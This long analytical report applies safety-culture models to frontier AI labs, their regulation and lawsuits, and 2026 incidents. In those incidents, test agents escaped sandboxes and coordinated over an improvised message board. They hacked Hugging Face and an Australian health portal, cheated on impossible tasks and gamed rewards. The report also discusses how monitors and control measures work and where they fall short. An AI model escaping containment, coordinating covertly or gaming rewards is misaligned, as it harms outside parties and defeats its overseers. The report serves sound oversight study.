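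A lab can manage the hazards that someone has identified, but it remains exposed to the others. Dobbe warns that it is naive to expect Leveson's methods to transfer straightforwardly to AI. He suggests they may be most useful for deciding whether to use an AI system at all.

The methods also take time and money. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) tried a version of Leveson's hazard analysis on AI products. In one scenario, a safety filter is poorly designed because the analyst had no time to review the data before launch. The analysis can help a company build a safety culture, but only companies that already value safety enough to pay for the analysis will adopt it.

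### Twelve launches are too few

Reason's informed culture depends on a steady supply of small failures. Without them, people may treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, but an AI lab has too few launches for that to be good evidence.

Even if none of the 12 launches Robinson oversaw at OpenAI caused a catastrophe, the risk per launch could still have been as high as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). Lowering this limit to 1 percent would take 299 launches without a catastrophe, or about 87 years at a rate of 12 launches every three and a half years.

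Even the 22 percent figure is too reassuring, because the launches were neither independent nor alike. The limit changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 12 launches | Highest risk compatible with a clean record |
|---|---|
| They are independent and equally risky | 22 percent per launch |
| They are independent, but each is one and a half times as risky as the one before | 72 percent at the twelfth launch |
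| A single shared condition, such as one hidden flaw, decides the outcome of all 12 | 95 percent, because 12 launches amount to one trial |

The true risks were probably far lower, but the launch record can't show that. Barkett and colleagues therefore want labs to treat past launches as precedent rather than proof of safety, and to produce new evidence for each generation of models.

Small failures, on the other hand, are plentiful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions by the company's own agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. This comes to roughly 21,000 blocked actions in a month, about ten times the number of reports NASA received from aviation each month in the mid-1990s. Many of the blocks may have been trivial or false alarms, and the count leaves out anything the monitor missed, but a lab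 with these records still has many cases to study.

A lab can learn about catastrophes from smaller failures only if both have the same causes. Brundage and colleagues cite a common belief among safety engineers that people can often anticipate catastrophic accidents by paying enough attention to process and near misses. A lab could check this after each serious incident by searching its logs from the previous six months for smaller versions of the same failure. If it seldom finds any, it needs other methods, such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that a project has already failed and works out why.

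### Procedures that keep changing

One test in Reason's decision tree is whether someone broke a workable and correct procedure, and Hudson's calculative company has a procedure for nearly everything. Manheim points out that most safety cultures developed around routines, such as checklists and drills for familiar dangers. He thinks most AI risks don't suit these routines, so labs will have to reinforce their culture in another way.

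Without an established standard, it is also hard to tell when practice has become worse. NASA's designers had expected no damage to the seals, so Vaughan could trace how the accepted level of damage rose. Barkett and colleagues observe that in a new industry, whatever companies currently do becomes the standard. A lab could partly solve this by writing down, before each training run, how many attempted escapes it would accept before stopping, to give investigators a baseline.

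Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that fast-changing technology makes the older lessons useless. Large online services change constantly and still achieve high reliability. Google staff who had worked in safety-critical industries identified four themes common to both kinds of work:

- preparing for disasters and testing the preparations
- reviewing failures afterwards
- automating routine operations
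- making decisions in a structured way.

These routines can stay the same even if the software changes every day. In chaos engineering, operators deliberately cause failures in a running service to practice recovering from them. An AI lab could similarly switch off the monitoring of a harmless agent without warning and time how long its team takes to stop the run.

So the models can still apply when a lab's work isn't stable, if the lab has stable ways of responding to change. The new rules also have to make sense to staff. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a forum post about AI labs, warns that people learn to ignore safety rules that seem to slow their work for no good reason. It suggests separating the important rules from those that mainly protect the organization from blame.

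### When designers run the system

INSAG assigned design and operation to different organizations, and Schein described operators and engineers as separate subcultures. In an AI lab, the same researchers often do both design and operation.

Dobbe describes how, when design and operation are separate jobs, designers and operators each form a mental model of the system. The two models diverge when operators find good reasons to depart from the written procedure, perhaps because they are short of time or have discovered a better method. System safety engineers try to reconcile the models at regular intervals.

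A researcher who both designs and runs a model doesn't have this gap, but also has no separate operator to point out mistakes in the design. A lab could fix this by having a team run models it didn't train and giving that team the authority to send a design back. The team would know each model less well than its designers do, but would be more likely to notice the designers' unexamined assumptions.

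The gap is widest with customers, who use the finished product in ways the designers never see. Schein's and Leveson's models both suggest that a lab should study how customers actually use an AI model instead of assuming they follow the lab's instructions.

### No regulator to set the minimum

Several models implicitly depend on a regulator. At the lowest stage of Hudson's ladder, a company does the legal minimum, but we learn little about a company by placing it there if the law requires almost nothing. Pilots have a reason to report mistakes to NASA because reporting can give them immunity from FAA fines, but immunity is no incentive if nobody can impose a penalty.

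There has never been much oversight of AI, although Barkett and colleagues write about it eroding. They call governance of the field "embryonic" and observe that people mostly gain the expertise to evaluate frontier models by building them. Outside bodies therefore fall further behind each year.

A mature regulator can fail too. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about certifying the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend investigators like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

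Companies sometimes create a minimum standard themselves. Kroll and colleagues write that industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and aviation changed when companies recognized that their survival depended on safe practices. They find this recognition uneven, at best, in technology companies and AI research.

A lab can't make this assumption true on its own. It can publish a standard and ask outsiders to check it, but it can also lower the standard later, as Anthropic did with its pledge. Laws are starting to set minimum standards for AI. Until those standards are in place, an assessor who borrows a model from aviation has to say which minimum standard they are using and who chose it.

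### When AI agents do the work

All the main models are about people, who worry about their careers, learn from colleagues and answer surveys. In frontier labs, AI agents now do much of the work.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Mint reports that in August Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led a task when it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee.

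Anthropic reported all these figures about itself and based its research index on internal records. It warns that counting lines of code overstates productivity gains. But even if the true shares were half as large, agents would still be doing a substantial part of the work.

People see only some of what agents do. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. People also set tasks and review code, but an agent can do a great deal between these checks.

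In Schein's model, newcomers learn a group's assumptions. AI agents do this differently, getting their habits from training, written instructions and the code they are given. Suppose engineers left a slow security check out of 40 scripts because those scripts handled nothing sensitive. An agent asked to write the next script may leave it out too, even though this one handles passwords. A new employee might have asked why the check was missing. If the agent doesn't ask, the engineers' old assumption affects work that none of them has looked at.

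In Reason's substitution test, an investigator considers whether a peer would have acted the same way in the same situation. With AI agents, the test gives almost the same answer every time, because another copy of the model would probably do much the same thing. The investigator should therefore look at who trained the agent, instructed it and gave it access. That seems right, but it makes the test useless for distinguishing one agent's mistake from another's. A safety climate survey of 30,000 copies would be just as uninformative, because even near-perfect agreement would in effect come from one respondent.

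This similarity also weakens the common safeguard of having one worker check another's work. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic presents these bugs as mistakes its engineers missed. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that Claude can catch mistakes in code Claude wrote, since the writer and the reviewer may have the same blind spots.

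Leveson's approach handles agents better than the other models because it already treats people, software and management as parts of one system. It also gives reasons to doubt that having a person watch the agents is enough. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed both the driver and Uber's "inadequate safety culture", including its failure to deal with drivers' complacency about the automation. Kroll and colleagues note that people make poor backups for automation because they lose track of what is happening when they aren't in control.

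Leveson recommends designing the work so that a supervisor has more than one way to stop it, can control it in small steps, and can see a reversible mistake before it does serious harm. A lab could apply this by limiting how much an agent may change before a person reviews the changes, even if agents then finish less work.

Culture among the remaining people may also change. One Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues used to ask each other for small favors, such as help with a script. Claude is faster, the employee wrote, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who came to fix the script might also have noticed an open internet connection, and Westrum thought safety depended partly on such informal contact. Another employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two people's impressions,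 but the second describes the mismatch Leveson warned about between a process and the understanding of the person who is supposed to control it.

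## How do AI rules, ratings and lawsuits define a lab's culture?

Anyone who wants to hold an AI lab to account for its culture must decide what would prove that the culture is good or bad. Three recent attempts rely on different evidence. The European Union's code for AI developers lists signs of a "healthy risk culture", a group of researchers rated what labs' safety frameworks promise, and California's attorney general blamed OpenAI's culture for a cyberattack. California's frontier AI law covers reporting and whistleblowers but imposes no duty concerning culture.

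### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

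The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on culture. In Measure 8.3, companies promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to make sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to those risks. The drafters didn't define risk culture, but they gave seven example indicators, which appear in shortened form in the table.

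| Indicator | Closest idea | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Schein's espoused values | Whether leaders act on what they say |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Westrum's information flow | Whether a challenge can change the decision |
| Incentives and independence help risk staff to judge without bias | Schein's view that leaders embed assumptions through rewards | How the company rewards everyone else |
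| In anonymous surveys, staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do it and understand the framework | Safety climate | Which teams answered, and whether they agreed |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | Reason's reporting and learning cultures | What "appropriately" means |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | Schein's artifacts | Whether workers trust the policy |
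| The company doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks | Reason's just culture | Most disclosures to anyone else |

The fifth indicator is probably the most useful, because it covers what happened to the reports. A lab that received 200 reports and did nothing but thank the people who sent them would have an active reporting channel without learning anything from it.

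The survey indicator is weaker. The Code sets no minimum response rate and doesn't require separate results from the teams that handle the hazards. Using a survey to prove compliance may also change the answers. Even in an anonymous survey, an employee who owns shares in the lab has a reason to say she is comfortable raising concerns, since a bad result could get the lab in trouble with the regulator.

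Two neighboring measures may do more for culture than the one that mentions it. Measure 8.2 requires a company's leaders to oversee whether the people managing systemic risks get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also describes an arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk management doesn't run research or product development. By Schein's ranking, a safety team may learn more from getting its computing power on time than from the chief executive's annual talk about the framework.

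The seven indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or". A company that follows the Code's list of arrangements for assigning responsibility can presume it has met that measure, but the drafters gave no such assurance for culture. A lab therefore can't be sure when it has done enough, and a regulator would find it hard to show that the lab has done too little. The easiest response is for the lab to describe its existing activities in a document. For example, a framework outline from METR (2025), partly derived from the Code, has a heading for "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", under which a lab could describe its training sessions.

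### Scoring what labs have written

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It treated risk culture, including whether staff can speak up, as one of six parts of risk governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

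The overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere's framework to 34 percent for Anthropic's. The median score for governance as a whole was 20 percent. A company that copied the best promise any of the 12 had made on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent for governance, so the companies could improve a lot by borrowing from each other.

The raters' governance criteria include whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on this, three companies scored 25 percent and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, another of the criteria. Companies could easily raise both scores with changes on paper. For example, a company could appoint a risk executive, describe the job in its framework and earn a better score before the new executive had questioned any decisions.

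Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. They also checked only whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and some of the scoring depended on their judgment. Suppose Lab A publishes an excellent policy on speaking up but quietly sidelines anyone who uses it, while Lab B has no written policy but its executives change their plans when a junior tester objects. Lab A would get the better score for speaking up. The rating is still useful because it shows outsiders which commitments they can hold a company to.

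The raters also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Readers can at least compare two versions of a framework and ask the company for its reasons. Vaughan used NASA's records to trace a series of decisions about what the organization would accept, and published frameworks let outsiders do a small part of this.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

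This gives labs a reason to word their promises vaguely. If one lab promises to stop training when a certain test fails and another says it "may consider" stopping, raters will prefer the first promise, but only the first lab can clearly break its word. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks, attached to important actions such as pausing development. They accept that some flexibility may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain.

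SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The narrow definition may be why California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported.

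The EU code treats cyberattacks differently, requiring its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They also have to track relevant information before a serious incident happens, because it may be lost by the time they realize they need it. But they only have to include near misses in a report if these form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident. Neither set of rules requires quite the information about near misses that Reason thought most valuable.

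SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause for the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

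None of these duties refers to culture, but several would support what Reason called a reporting culture. The monthly update would, for example, because people are more likely to report a second problem if they hear what happened to the first. The main gap is in who gets protection. A product engineer who happens to find a dangerous flaw may not count as someone responsible for these risks, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

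Neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety researcher. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter also thought existing protections had gaps, and they recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

### California's claim about OpenAI's culture

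California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

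Bonta's opening argument is mostly about OpenAI's conduct. He alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, removed safeguards from models while it trained and experimented with them, and kept testing despite evidence that its defenses were too weak. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.

Any claim about OpenAI's culture depends heavily on whether the company ignored those signs or missed them. If staff saw them and carried on, they may well have cared more about speed than safety. If nobody saw them, the monitoring was poor, but the people who relied on it might have been quite cautious.

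Bonta doesn't need to settle this to win. His two claims are that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that it created a public nuisance. He uses OpenAI's culture to explain these alleged violations, but a court could accept both claims without deciding what anyone at OpenAI believed or valued.

OpenAI explains the attack differently. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the company's view that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is compatible with Bonta's explanation, since people decide which safeguards an agent will face, but it emphasizes the technology rather than those decisions.

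OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected to the state singling out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also listed what OpenAI had done since the attack, including publishing independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company denied stonewalling the attorney general and said it had found no other incident as severe. Attorney General Bonta's office disagrees, and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

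Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed with three other organizations, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

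If every lab has the same problem, a culture unique to OpenAI can't fully explain it. The labs might share a culture, or they might all be using a technology that nobody can control well. OpenAI could still be at fault, because a practice can be careless even if everyone follows it. The best evidence for Bonta's explanation would be that another lab saw similar early signs and stopped its tests, while OpenAI carried on.

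Bonta repeated his charge in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (Reuters, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The more important step would be discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

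Other lawsuits already use warnings from inside OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about a user's declining mental health, quotes Jan Leike's 2024 resignation statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The lawyers use it to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous, which is a separate question from whether Leike was right about its culture. His statement is good evidence that the company had heard the criticism, but weaker evidence of how its staff ran security tests two years later.

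### Which evidence comes closest to culture?

| Source of the judgment | What it treats as evidence | What that evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Policies, surveys, use of reporting channels and treatment of people who report | A false belief that the whole staff shares |
| Stelling and colleagues' ratings | The text of a safety framework | Whether anyone follows it |
| California's lawsuit | Conduct, and internal messages if the case reaches discovery | Whether other labs would have acted in the same way |
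| SB 53 | A published framework, incident reports, reporting channels and any retaliation | Most near misses |

Internal messages probably come closest to showing the assumptions Schein was interested in, because people write them without a regulator in mind. They are also easy to misuse. Lawyers look for messages that help their side, so a single "we'll fix it after launch" could appear in court without the 30 messages in which colleagues decided that the fault was harmless. Even Vaughan and the presidential commission disagreed about the Challenger launch, though they had far more than a few quotations to work from. Once messages have been used in court, employees may also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave less evidence for later investigators.

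A follower of Schein would object that most of these sources concern the surface of a culture. If regulators reward what a lab can document, the lab may spend its effort on documents. Those documents will never include the assumptions that everyone at the lab shares, because nobody thinks to write them down.

Regulators can reasonably reply that a company is entitled to know in advance what the law requires, and that a regulator can't fairly fine people for taking something for granted. A judge can't order engineers to worry more, either. Ho thinks a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, which is a practice, and Reason would have approved of starting with practices.

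The reply justifies asking for observable evidence, but it doesn't justify settling for a policy. A regulator could ask what happened to the people who used the policy. Suppose 40 employees at a lab raised safety concerns last year and 12 of them (30 percent) have since left, compared with 10 percent of colleagues in similar jobs. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It wouldn't prove retaliation, because employees who were already unhappy may be more likely both to complain and to leave. But the regulator could interview the 12 who left, who could describe how the lab treats bad news without worrying about their jobs there.

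## What do the models explain about the 2026 breaches by AI agents?

California's lawsuit leaves open whether OpenAI ignored or missed the signs that its agents were escaping before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By OpenAI's own account, some employees saw the signs and let the tests continue, while leaders who dealt with a later incident didn't know about the most important sign. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates these events precisely enough to analyze them with each model of safety culture.

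### What people at OpenAI knew

The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

| Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
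| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
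| 19 July | Another alert came in, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next |

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or what it meant that agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They dealt with the flaws they knew about, and the tests restarted. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices behind these decisions.

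OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

An outside investigation reveals little about OpenAI's staff. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. METR also admits that it took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting investigators when it drafted the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

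OpenAI has since added layers of isolation to its research systems and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It is also defining which kinds of misbehavior staff must escalate and who may stop a run. The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued by default because staff saw no need to stop it.

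OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it improved its monitors using what it learned from the breach. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Models of safety culture address why people gave the agents the opportunity to attack and left them running, but they don't explain why the agents attacked. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.

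### Anthropic's breaches and the Australian portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

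Anthropic began the review on 23 July and halted its cybersecurity tests that day. It had identified all three breaches by the next day. On 27 July it notified the organizations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its findings. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox has no unintended connection, and to check that the task has a solution. It paused riskier training for several weeks, after OpenAI had paused some of its own for two weeks (Nolan, 2026).

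Its explanation changed too. In July it considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed two alignment failures: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

In June an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, so notification took between 10 and 40 days.

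### What did staff take for granted?

A follower of Schein would ask why leaving the test running on 27 June seemed reasonable. Staff may have treated whatever happened during a test as part of the test, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

Both companies seem to have guarded models in use more carefully than models under test. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research runs. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April, and later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations". It also acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets can look low-risk. If rival companies both overlooked the risks of testing, the assumption that tests are safe may be common in the profession rather than specific to either company.

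Testers have to switch off safeguards that block a model's actions, or they can't measure what it can do, but a monitor that only alerts people needn't distort the result. Cost might also explain why the tests had too little of this alert-only monitoring, because reading the reasoning of tens of thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power. To tell whether habit or cost was the cause, an investigator would need the on-call staff's notes from 27 June and any requests for better monitoring that managers had turned down.

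### What happened to the near misses?

Applying Reason's model means checking whether the people running a system knew about its recent near misses and changed anything because of them. OpenAI had two clear near misses, in May and June, before the July incident. The July response included some learning, since staff closed a flaw and reported it to the software's maker within a day or so. But they didn't have the information they needed to see that the problem was bigger.

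This is the most useful result any of the models gives, because it identifies where to look, between the responders of 27 June and the leaders of 5 July. It doesn't explain why the information got lost. People may have been reluctant to bother their superiors, which would be a matter of culture, or a shift may have ended without anyone passing on the notes. OpenAI offers another reason, that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A responder who can't find the right category for a problem may send it to the wrong team, even if she is willing to report it.

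Under Reason's decision tree, the on-call staff would probably not be culpable, if the public account is complete. OpenAI is only now writing rules on what behavior requires escalation, which suggests the staff had no clear rule to break. They would pass the substitution test if other experienced responders would have handled the same alert the same way.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also says that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", which fits Reason's approach, but evidence that it does so would have to come from the people who made the mistakes.

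### One company, several responses

On 27 June, staff traced the activity to its source and carried on without fixing the problem. Westrum's six responses to an anomaly don't include this one. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone silenced or moved the people who found the problem.

OpenAI's response on 5–6 July was a local fix. After 20 July, it made changes across its research systems, which is a global fix. It also investigated how training had encouraged the behavior, which is inquiry. An unchanged culture can't explain why the response changed so much in a few weeks. A simpler explanation is that companies investigate harder when they have harmed an outsider. OpenAI's response to the next escape that harms nobody and that no outsider notices would be better evidence of its type of culture.

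Anthropic's search of its logs was close to a global fix, because it was checking for a fault that another company had found. It then went further and deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what would happen, which clearly counts as inquiry. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. A critic might still count part of the July post as public relations, since it listed four ways in which Anthropic's incidents compared well with OpenAI's. Anthropic was more critical of itself in its August account, perhaps because it had learned more by then or had faced more criticism.

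The delay in the Australian case could have been encapsulation, in which an organization keeps bad news where few people will hear it, or OpenAI might just have needed time to confirm what its agent had reached. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection, so it had no fixed habit of keeping quiet. But Hugging Face already knew about its breach, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence in that case. An investigator would want the date on which someone at OpenAI first concluded that the Australian access was real, and the messages about when to tell Australia.

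### Stages and surveys

Both companies look reactive on a maturity ladder. OpenAI overhauled its security after the breach, and Anthropic searched for breaches after OpenAI's. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic's April incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests its own systems would have caught it. Anthropic found all three of its breaches within a day or so of starting to look, so an earlier search might not have taken much effort. But before July, it didn't know that it should search for such breaches.

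The label also leaves out work that began earlier. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of a training run after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments, and put those back only after repairs. An assessor could reasonably have called this work proactive, but would have rated Anthropic's checks on outside test environments poorly.

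A rating of "reactive" on the safety culture ladder mostly repeats what the dates show. The ladder would have explained more if someone had used it to rate each area before April and had given contractors the lowest score.

Safety climate research has even less evidence to draw on, because neither company's reports include a staff survey. A survey in June could have asked on-call staff and testers whether they believed they could stop a run without getting into trouble. A survey taken now couldn't show what they believed then, because everyone knows about the breach. Workload is an obvious alternative explanation. Someone who has handled 40 alerts in a shift may let the next one pass even if managers would support a decision to stop.

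### What counted as evidence that a test was safe?

The study of epistemic cultures draws attention to the tests themselves. Machine learning researchers usually see a task that no model has solved as a hard one that leaves room for a better score. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But METR says the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

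Impossible tasks were a hazard as well as a measurement defect, because agents given them started looking for ways to cheat. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The physicists Knorr Cetina studied might have found the hazard sooner, because they spend so much time studying their instruments' errors.

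Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation too. Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but nobody had properly checked whether this was true. In a follow-up, Anthropic adds that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those audits now include a task with no legitimate solution, to test what a model does when it gets stuck.

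Ordinary error could explain part of what happened. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a task has a solution, and two companies can misunderstand each other about a network setting. A configuration error explains why the connection was open, but not why nobody tested it before running a hacking agent. If a rushed schedule left no time to check, haste would be a better explanation than research habits. Records of how long testers had to prepare, and of whether anyone had asked for the unsolved tasks to be removed, would help show which explanation is right.

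### Hindsight and unequal disclosure

The decision of 27 June looks bad because readers know what happened two weeks later. OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of similar alerts its staff handled. If they handled 300 that month and the other 299 were harmless, letting the test run may have been what any colleague would have done.

An investigator could reduce this bias by collecting 30 alerts from May to July, removing the dates, and asking experienced responders from other companies which runs they would have stopped. If most would have stopped the 27 June run but few of the other runs, the warning was clear at the time. If they would have stopped nearly all the runs or hardly any, the warning stands out only in retrospect.

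These accounts are also a poor basis for ranking the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) could report the missed warnings because OpenAI had published them. Anthropic says nobody there knew about the open connection until July, but failing to notice a problem for three months isn't clearly better than noticing it and misjudging it. Axios adds that Meta has also admitted its models hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A lab with no published breaches may have safer tests or may not have searched its logs.

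| Model | What it explained | What it only redescribed | What evidence would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schein's three levels | Why two rivals might both guard tests less than models in use | The decision to continue on 27 June | Notes from that day, and rejected requests for monitoring |
| Reason's informed culture | Why leaders fixed one problem and missed a larger one | The failure to pass on the warning | The path each warning took, and a blind review of similar alerts |
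| Westrum's six responses | Little, since one company gave several responses | The change from a local fix to inquiry | The response to an escape that harms nobody |
| Maturity stages | Little, though separate ratings could have exposed weak checks on contractors | The order of events, as "reactive" | Ratings of each area from before the breaches |
| Safety climate | Nothing, for lack of data | Nothing | A survey of testers and on-call staff from June |
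| Epistemic cultures | Why unsolved tasks and unchecked sandboxes seemed normal | Possibly a configuration error | Testers' schedules, and any earlier objections to the tasks |
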